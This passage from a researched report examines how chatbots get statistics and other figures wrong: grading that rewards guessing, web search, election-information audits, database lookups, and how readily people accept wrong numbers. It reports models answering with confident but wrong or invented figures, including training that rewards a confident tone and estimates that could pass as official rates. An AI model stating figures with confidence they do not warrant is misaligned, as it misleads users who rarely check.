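The same figures show that GPT-5-mini was good at recognizing what it did not know. The instruction cut abstentions by about 62 percentage points, raising right answers by 5.8 points and wrong ones by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the new guesses were right. In FinDendro, by contrast, GPT-5 usually gave the right value when it added a disclaimer, but it had four options to help it.

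### Would better grading help?

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess only when it is worthwhile. Stating a penalty of one point raised the net scores of all four large models on SimpleQA. Grok 4 rose from 2 to 22, GPT-5 from 5 to 18, and Gemini 3 Pro from 43 to 46. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty grew.

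The four models abstained far too rarely. With penalties of three and nine points for an error, all four had negative scores unless they also used the two-answer check. Without the check, they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error makes it more cautious, but it can't make its confidence accurate.

Besides grading, another likely cause of overconfidence is that companies train models on people's ratings of their replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this training rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is correct. If raters don't look up each figure, they may prefer a precise "$48.2 million" to "I don't know". Penalties for wrong answers in public tests would not remove that incentive.

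The evidence that grading changes what companies build is also indirect. Artificial Analysis included its error-penalizing test in its main ranking of models, and the best net scores then rose quickly, as would be expected if grading influenced development. But companies had their own reasons to reduce false answers, and GPT-5-mini was abstaining on most SimpleQA questions before this test existed. The improvement does show that developers can greatly reduce wrong answers without reducing right ones.

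Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed test, which always states a threshold, is unlike ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. They also acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the question, since a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator.

Grading answers as right, wrong or abstained suits names better than figures. A chatbot might reply that U.S. inflation in June 2023 was "about 3%, probably between 2.8% and 3.4%". The reader learns both the likely value and how far to trust it, which is more useful than a flat "3.2%" or a refusal. A test that accepts only the exact rate or an abstention has no good way to give that answer credit.

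## Does web search fix the problem?

With web search, a chatbot can copy a figure from a page, so the model's recall matters much less. In tests, search prevents a large share of wrong answers, and it can find major statistics within a day of their release. Most remaining errors occur because the chatbot doesn't search or finds a poor page.

Suppose someone asks again about U.S. headline inflation in June 2023. A chatbot that answers from the web has to get five things right:

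1. It has to run a search instead of answering from memory.
2. The query has to name the month, because a search for "US inflation rate" will mostly bring up the latest figure.
3. It has to pick a good source. The results may include the official release, a preview with economists' forecasts and an old forum post.
4. It has to read the right value. The release gives 0.2% for June alone and 3.0% for 12 months.
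5. It has to put that value in the reply, even if training has made another one more likely.

### How much search helps

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured the gains from search for four models, in tests run in August 2026. The models could search at most twice per question. Of the questions, 783 covered fixed facts from before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training, and another 288 covered facts that had changed since their training data ended, such as who currently runs a company. For the last column, Kale's software ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

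| Model | Fixed facts, no search | Fixed facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, Google results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

GPT-5-mini with search beat the larger GPT-5 without search on fixed facts. Each search cost about one cent, so search is a cheap substitute for a larger model.

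Search corrects wrong answers far more often than it introduces errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 of the fixed facts. Search corrected 295 of its answers from memory and replaced 33 right answers with wrong ones. Another 143 were wrong both with and without search.

The changed facts are a harder test because memory can only supply an outdated answer. GPT-5 got 71% of them right, 21% wrong after searching, and 8% wrong without searching.

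The same models got 85% to 91% right when they received Google's results (last column), which suggests that reading the results is not the main difficulty. This set-up changed the search engine and the query and made searching compulsory, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped most.

Most of the changed facts were about people in particular positions, so these percentages may not apply to statistics. The two-search limit probably lowered the scores, since chatbots often run more searches in ordinary use.

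Kale also reports that search made the models overconfident, but the size of this effect is doubtful. With search, GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, so its confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 9 points on average. Its reported calibration error was 17 points, which overconfidence alone can't explain.

### When chatbots search

A model's poor estimate of what it can recall can affect whether it searches the web. In the FinDendro test, GPT-5 understated what it could recall and Llama-3.3-70B overstated it. If their searching followed the same pattern, GPT-5 would run some unnecessary searches, at a cent each, and Llama would give wrong figures from memory.

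Models differ enormously in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 messages from real users. A separate model scored the factual accuracy of the replies on a scale up to 5:

| Model | Messages that led to a search | Score with search | Same messages, search off | Score for messages without a search |
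|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Search raised the score by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models. Claude searched most often and scored slightly lower with search than without it. The scores are rough, because human raters' scores were within one point of the scoring model's only 67% to 77% of the time. Models from different companies also acted as judges, so the scores are best compared within a row.

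All four models scored highest on the messages for which they didn't search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are quite good at detecting when they can do without search. The scores may also be higher because those messages were easier.

Kale's results give some further support to the first explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly recalled 36% of the fixed facts it later searched for and 79% of those it didn't, so it mostly searched when it needed to. But on the changed facts, whose wording pointed to the present, the four models failed to search 6% to 13% of the time, and every one of those answers was wrong.

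The developer's instructions also affect how often a model searches. OpenAI's o4-mini searched the web when answering 634 of the 1,000 messages under its own instructions, and 478 under the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. The lower figure is still more than three times that of GPT-5.3-chat, so the model seems to matter more than the instructions.

In everyday use, chatbots write most replies without searching the web. In 171,264 conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 volunteers, ChatGPT searched for about 6% of its replies and Claude for about 3%. These conversations include older ones, and many messages were probably requests that needed no facts. The share of replies that used a search has been rising on all four platforms studied, and travel questions lead to a search more often than health questions.

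### Queries and sources

Kale examined a sample of the errors from failed searches to find their causes. A badly worded query caused 45% of GPT-5-mini's errors on changed facts, and a poor or outdated source caused another 45%. In 11%, the model found the right information but didn't use it correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 44%, 40% and 16%.

A bad query often leaves out an essential detail, such as the time period. In the volunteers' conversations, chatbots tended to add exact dates, places and names in later search rounds. A chatbot that stops after one round may therefore use results for the wrong month. ChatGPT ran about three queries per message on average and received 43 links, while Claude ran fewer than two and received 17.

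The sources that web search returns depend heavily on the chatbot. Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither appeared in Claude's. The ten most common sites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. A Reddit post may quote an inflation rate correctly, but it is less likely than an official table to specify whether the rate is seasonally adjusted or has since changed.

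Even after a search, part of a reply can come from memory. Amani and colleagues split replies into single claims and checked each against the pages the chatbot had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages. For ChatGPT, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link next to them.

A chatbot asked about inflation in the United States and Canada could take the U.S. rate from an official page and the Canadian rate from memory, then give both in one sentence with a single link. Between 14% and 53% of claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok came from pages that the chatbot had retrieved but didn't cite, which makes those claims harder to check. Invented links were rare, at 1% to 2%.

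### When the page and the model's memory disagree

Suppose a model learned from news reports that an economy grew 2.0%, but the page it retrieves gives the revised figure, 2.9%. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme version of this conflict in *MemoReason*. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones, while keeping the text consistent. For example, parts still added up to their totals and events stayed in order. Nine models were given both versions of the text and answered questions about each.

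All nine models did worse on the altered texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means its error rate rose by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

The models rarely ignored the altered text and gave the real-world answer from memory. On questions that required some reasoning, 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers matched the original fact, compared with at most 1.0% on questions whose answer was stated in the text. Familiar facts still seem to make a text easier for the models to work with.

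A revised growth rate is closer to another of their experiments, in which they altered only some of the details, because the country and quarter on the page would be familiar and only the value would be new. Accuracy fell as the altered share rose towards half, then partly recovered as the texts became fully fictional. They attribute the dip to conflict between the text and what the models recall about the unaltered details. A single unfamiliar number on a familiar page may therefore cause more errors than an entirely new subject, though they didn't test official statistics.

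These results are mostly reassuring for someone who wants a figure from an official page. They also mean that a model will usually repeat any mistake on the page. A model should copy figures from the Bureau's latest release but not from an outdated forum post.

### Fresh economic figures

The most direct evidence on economic statistics comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*. They gave four models web search and asked them every hour to estimate U.S. statistics that agencies had not yet published. For three releases in April 2026, they kept asking GPT-5 for five days after publication. Within a day, its answers settled on the official figures of 3.3% for inflation, 4.3% for unemployment and 2.0% for economic growth.

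GPT-5's knowledge ends in 2024, so it could not have recalled any of these figures. Search fixes the problem for recent headline statistics. But these are among the most widely reported numbers in the world, and a small company's revenue or a county's median income will be harder to find.

When GPT-5 explained its estimates for the summer of 2026, 62% of its citations were to official statistical sources, and fewer than 3% were to Reddit. The prompt told it to prefer official sources, which probably helped, and users can give the same instruction.

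GPT-5 also calculated well. The researchers extracted 652 calculations from its explanations and redid them, and 93.4% matched within 2%.

A greater danger is that a chatbot will estimate a figure that hasn't been published yet. In early April 2026, GPT-5 put March inflation at around 2.7%, well below the 3.3% that the Bureau later published. The prompt always required a number and allowed no explanation. In ordinary use, GPT-5 might well have mentioned that the figure was not out. Still, a user who saw only "2.7%" could easily take it for the official rate.

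Some of these estimates appeared in no source. In one case, GPT-5 started from U.S. output of $24,066 billion, added expected growth and got $24,379 billion. It then lowered the result to $24,050 billion because of "mixed signals" in other data. Such adjustments are normal in forecasting, but they would be an error if someone wanted a published statistic.

The estimates were respectable forecasts. The researchers scored them by how well they predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of zero meant they did as well as the consensus of professional economists. Over six months, GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie. It did better than the economists on production, but the four models as a group did worse on consumer demand and inflation.

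### What audits of real products found

Most of these experiments ran models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the products people use. For instance, Amani and colleagues found that Grok sends several queries at once in its consumer product but one at a time through the developer interface. Audits of consumer products are therefore a useful check, although they rarely include questions about statistics.

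The largest recent audit concerns voting. Election deadlines resemble dated statistics because the answer depends on the place and the year, and the date from the last election looks plausible. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the audit, which was for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

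About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so someone who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote.

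Gardner names the products but not the model versions or search settings. The 151,872 answers collected by then contained nearly 1.6 million citations, about ten per answer, so search was probably on for most of them.

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude, saying that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

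The audit also gives some evidence on the AI summaries that many people read above their search results. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors across all questions, and the other five products, including both of Google's, produced the rest. Google's summaries therefore seem to have done much better than the two worst chatbots, at least on elections.

For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of replies were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

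A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when a correct page is on the web. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated the misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. Either the chatbots didn't search for those claims, or they failed to find or use the fact checks.

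### Do older audits still count?

Chatbot companies can fairly object that many well-known audits tested products that no longer exist. In January 2024, about 50 experts rated about half of five models' answers to common election questions inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Llama 2, for example, told Californians that they could vote by text message. The organizers explained in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots.

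Two audits from 2025 tested AI products that search the web. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes poor sourcing as well as factual errors, so it overstates how often the facts were wrong.

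Newer results are mostly better. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search to voters, but AI tools were becoming more accurate.

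The share of wrong answers fell from about 50% in 2024 to 13.9% in October 2026, which also suggests real progress, although the two election audits used different questions, products and standards. The objection is a good reason to ignore the old percentages, but a weaker reason to trust current products in general, since ChatGPT and Claude differed by a factor of three in the same month.

### Direct connections to databases

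Velez suggested that election tools should ideally draw on a curated, verified database instead of the open web. Anthropic has moved in this direction. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported plans for Claude to answer state-specific questions about polling places and identification rules, and to provide official results.

A direct connection to a statistical agency's data would let the model send a structured request, such as one for U.S. consumer prices in June 2023, and receive a value from the agency's own records rather than from forum posts or outdated articles. The model would still have to choose the right series and period, which can be difficult.

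*TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) shows how difficult it is to check claims against time series. The dataset contains 304 claims that fact-checkers had examined and 400 yearly series from Our World in Data. Many of the series are easy to confuse, such as total, cumulative and per-person carbon dioxide emissions. A model chose series by their titles and descriptions, then chose countries and years. It then received the data and judged whether they supported the claim, refuted it, gave conflicting evidence or were insufficient.

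Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict on 63.6% of claims and GPT-5.2 on 62.9%. Always answering "refuted" would have been right for about 54%. Both models did poorly at selecting the data, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1:

score = F1 × (years in both selections / years in either selection)

F1 is 1 if the model picks exactly the series that human annotators picked, and falls for each one missed or added. If a claim needs two series and the model picks those two plus two irrelevant ones, F1 is 0.67. If the model also takes only 2000–2009 when the annotators took 2000–2019, the second part of the score is 0.5, and multiplying the two parts gives 0.33. Gemini's average score was 0.28 and GPT-5.2's was 0.26.

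Even a small mistake in which years the data covers can change the verdict. In 2021, Boris Johnson made a claim about British emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini used data up to 2019 and found that it supported the claim. The annotators disagreed because they included 2020, when the pandemic hit the economy.

Strong and Vlachos excluded claims that a simple lookup could settle, so a request for one well-defined figure should succeed much more often. Some of the models' low scores may reflect reasonable disagreement about which data were relevant, since the annotators themselves didn't always agree.

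A database also can't supply a figure that no one has published yet. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a commercial financial-analysis tool, its estimates of upcoming statistics didn't improve significantly. The study didn't test whether such tools help with looking up past values.

Revisions also remain a problem. A statistical database usually returns the latest value, so a chatbot connected to one could answer "2.9%" when asked what growth rate the agency first announced, even though the agency announced 2.0%. For the chatbot to get this right, the request has to specify the publication date as well as the quarter, and the database has to keep its old figures.

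## What happens when people rely on a wrong figure?

A wrong figure does little harm if the reader checks it before using it. Most chatbot users say they check at least sometimes, but records of their clicks suggest they rarely open the sources.

### How often people check

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 U.S. adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The most common methods included searching online for more information and reviewing the chatbot's own sources. The importance of the subject was a reason to check for 39% of them.

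Measured behavior is less encouraging. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the web browsing of 900 U.S. adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary:

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
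| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The differences remained after the researchers controlled for search wording and personal habits, but they don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. The 1% is slightly too low because it counts only the first three sources in each summary. Many searches also concern things that nobody needs to verify.

Chatbot users may click more often. In a British survey by Ipsos, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). That is a share of users, not of answers, so it could include someone who opens one link a month. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT's references,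 at about 12%, yet the students' average satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above four out of five. The sample is very small, but the instruction to judge accuracy should have made the students check more than usual.

Whether someone checks a chatbot's answer seems to depend mostly on personal habit. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could visit any website or click a button to search Google, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 people opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They were less likely to check if they trusted chatbots in general, and more likely to open ordinary web pages if they thought the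 question was hard for a chatbot. Participants knew the extension was recording their visits and earned a small reward for accuracy, so people probably check less at home.

Some people intend to check information but may never do it. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who looked for information with ChatGPT and with Google. Three of their written reflections mentioned intending to verify something, but none described doing so.

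### Why a wrong number is hard to notice

People usually ask for a figure because they don't know it, so they can judge the answer only by whether it looks right. Wrong figures from a model usually look right. If a chatbot wrongly puts U.S. inflation in June 2023 at 3.4%, the figure seems reasonable because prices were rising at the time. An answer of 34% would make most people suspicious, but models rarely make such large mistakes about a familiar statistic.

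A page of search results gives the reader more information than a chatbot's reply, which typically contains one figure and makes any links less prominent. The page might show the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 3.0%, the previous month's 4.0% and an economist's forecast, each with a publisher and a date. Working out why the figures differ takes time, but the reader can see that they do. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) says one advantage of ordinary search is that people can see whether sources agree and who published them.

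Their experiment involved this kind of hidden disagreement. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business by comparing the cars' ratios of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In the last pair, the tool tended to give the cargo space of a Toyota 4Runner with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with them down. This made the car with more space appear to have less.

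People using the tool chose about as accurately as people using the search engine, and finished faster, when the tool's figures were reliable. But they relied too much on its figures when those were wrong. The wrong cargo space figure was a real measurement of the right car in the right units, so it didn't look odd. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but newer models can still give one version of a statistic in place of another.

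In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues colored the parts of a reply that were more likely to be wrong. People then spotted false information much more often and made better decisions. A chatbot could color figures in the same way, provided the model's confidence was lower for wrong figures than for right ones.

### How wrong answers affect judgment

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 U.S. adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot reply about caring for a houseplant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions were wrong. The correct reply about labetalol gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. The wrong physics reply multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, and got 8 meters per second squared rather than 2.

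On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right replies at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Some of them also saw a label or sentence expressing high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the reply was right. In this group, high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same as the difference between right and wrong replies.

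A confidence label can also mislead because people disagree about what it means. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale when the researchers revealed that a reply was wrong. But someone who gets a wrong revenue figure from a chatbot usually isn't told that it's wrong.

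The experiment used only three questions and measured opinions rather than decisions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to answer hard questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance and made half of them wrong. They also varied whether a reply included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

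| Contents of the reply | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When the chatbot Theta gave an answer without an explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or not. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

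However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any of those sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

One of Theta's wrong replies concerned population figures. It claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Those numbers refute the claim:

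213 / 430 ≈ 0.50

Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. So some readers notice when the numbers in a reply don't fit together, but they have nothing to compare when a reply gives only one inflation rate or share price.

Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a friendly chatbot that used emojis and opened with praise for the question. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with this chatbot as with a neutral one. People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to accept wrong answers about it.

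In the same experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but the researchers had chosen questions on which search results often mislead. A person who checks an inflation rate on the website of the agency that publishes it should do much better.

### Documented consequences

Outside experiments, there is good evidence that chatbots influence decisions and much weaker evidence that a particular wrong figure caused harm.

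Investors are the best-measured group. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages during U.S. trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Individual investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during the outages than at the same times on the previous five trading days. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) reports that Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University also found that trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. Because outages happen for reasons unrelated to the stock market, these findings are strong evidence that investors use ChatGPT when they trade, but they don't show that it gave them wrong figures or lost them money.

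Some investors may benefit from using ChatGPT. Koziatek (2025), in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, describes research showing that individual investors' trading has become more like that of institutions since ChatGPT's release, especially around earnings calls. He, by contrast, found that when ChatGPT was available, some selling by individuals looked like a shared overreaction, because prices later recovered. Neither result depends on whether the model recalled a revenue figure or share price correctly.

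The rescue of three novice hikers stranded on Mount Shasta, California, comes closer to a case of harm from a wrong quantity. Rangers reached them on August 31, 2026. The hikers told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. According to a statement from the office, quoted in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), Gemini had advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required".

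The event is well documented, but Gemini's role is less clear. The group reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, then lost the route in the dark, and one of them injured his knee. They had planned an eight-hour ascent but were out for several days, so even advice suited to the plan would have left them with too little. The published account doesn't include their questions to Gemini or the amounts it recommended. The account supports the claim that bad advice contributed to the danger, but it can't show whether a wrongly recalled figure was the cause.

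Similarly, the 2026 audit of voting information counted wrong answers about deadlines and procedures, but not any people who missed a chance to vote because of those answers.

### Effects beyond a single user

When people guess independently, their errors partly cancel out. When many of them ask the same model, they can all make the same error. Suppose that n people each estimate an inflation rate, that they share an error of b percentage points, and that their individual errors have a typical size of s. The typical error of their average estimate is:

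√(b² + s²/n)

If 100 people make independent errors, typically of one percentage point, their average is typically off by 0.1 points. If a chatbot tells them all 3.4% instead of 3.0%, they also share an error of 0.4 points, and their average is off by about 0.41 points. Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 reduces this only to 0.40 points.

A study by He suggests that investors trade more alike when they can use the same chatbot. One common pattern explained 17.0% of short-term price movements across the market in normal periods, but only 11.4% during ChatGPT outages. Because He had no access to the investors' questions or the chatbot's replies, the idea that investors share wrong figures remains conjecture. Any such effect should also be weaker when a model is unsure of a figure, because different users will then get different answers.

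A second effect concerns people who ask about poorly documented places. Researchers have measured the gaps in recall between countries, but not the harm to the people affected. A simple example shows how the harm could build up. Suppose that everyone checks half of the figures they receive, and that checking always reveals an error:

| Figures about | Wrong figures per 100 | Wrong figures the user keeps |
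|---|---|---|
| A well-documented country | 10 | 5 |
| A poorly documented country | 30 | 15 |

People who ask about the second country would have to check about five in six figures to be left with only five wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that people won't adjust their habits on their own, since each person tended to check either every question or none. Official pages for the second country may also be harder to find, which would make each check less effective.

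False figures could also spread to later models. Someone copies a chatbot's wrong revenue figure into an article, software collects the article for training, and the next model learns the figure. Each step is plausible, although a false figure for U.S. inflation would appear alongside thousands of correct copies. If a small company's correct revenue appears on only two web pages, three articles with the same mistake would outnumber them.

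This is still conjecture about statistics. Measuring the effect would require finding a figure that first appeared in a chatbot's reply, tracing it onto the web and into a training collection, and then testing a later model. The false figure could also mislead people much sooner, because a chatbot with web search can find the article as soon as it is online.

### Do people do better without a chatbot?

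People also make mistakes when they use search engines or rely on memory, so the errors of chatbot users mean little without a comparison group. Warren and colleagues showed every participant a chatbot's reply, and Yazan and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot, so neither experiment can show how many people would have found the right answer without a chatbot.

Studies comparing chatbots with search engines, several of which Yazan and colleagues review, mostly find little difference in users' overall accuracy. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) asked people to pick the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google, and the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites without doing worse. Liang and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's chatbot with its search engine on 24 tasks. People performed equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot.

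Searching can also mislead people. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), people who searched online to check false or misleading news articles became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. The players' low scores on numerical questions in the Japanese quiz study suggest that human memory isn't a safe alternative either.

However, two studies found that using AI can lower people's accuracy. In an earlier experiment by Kim's team (2024), people who answered medical questions with an AI tool were less accurate than those without one, even though they could search the web. Si and colleagues (2024) found that people checked claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations as with Wikipedia passages overall, but less accurately when ChatGPT was wrong.

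Much depends on how often the chatbot errs, and experiments usually set this rate artificially high. Kim and colleagues made half of Theta's answers wrong. Averaged over the four kinds of reply, people were right 74.7% of the time when Theta was right and 23.5% when it was wrong. For a chatbot that is right on a share *a* of questions, this gives:

share of people right = 0.747 × a + 0.235 × (1 − a)

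| Chatbot right | People right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 49% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 95% | 72% |

In a pilot study, people answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, so a chatbot that was right 80% of the time would probably have helped. The calculation assumes that people would trust a more accurate chatbot no more than they trusted Theta, which is doubtful. If they did behave the same way with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, about 24 of every 100 answers would be wrong because people rejected a correct reply, and about four because they accepted a false one.
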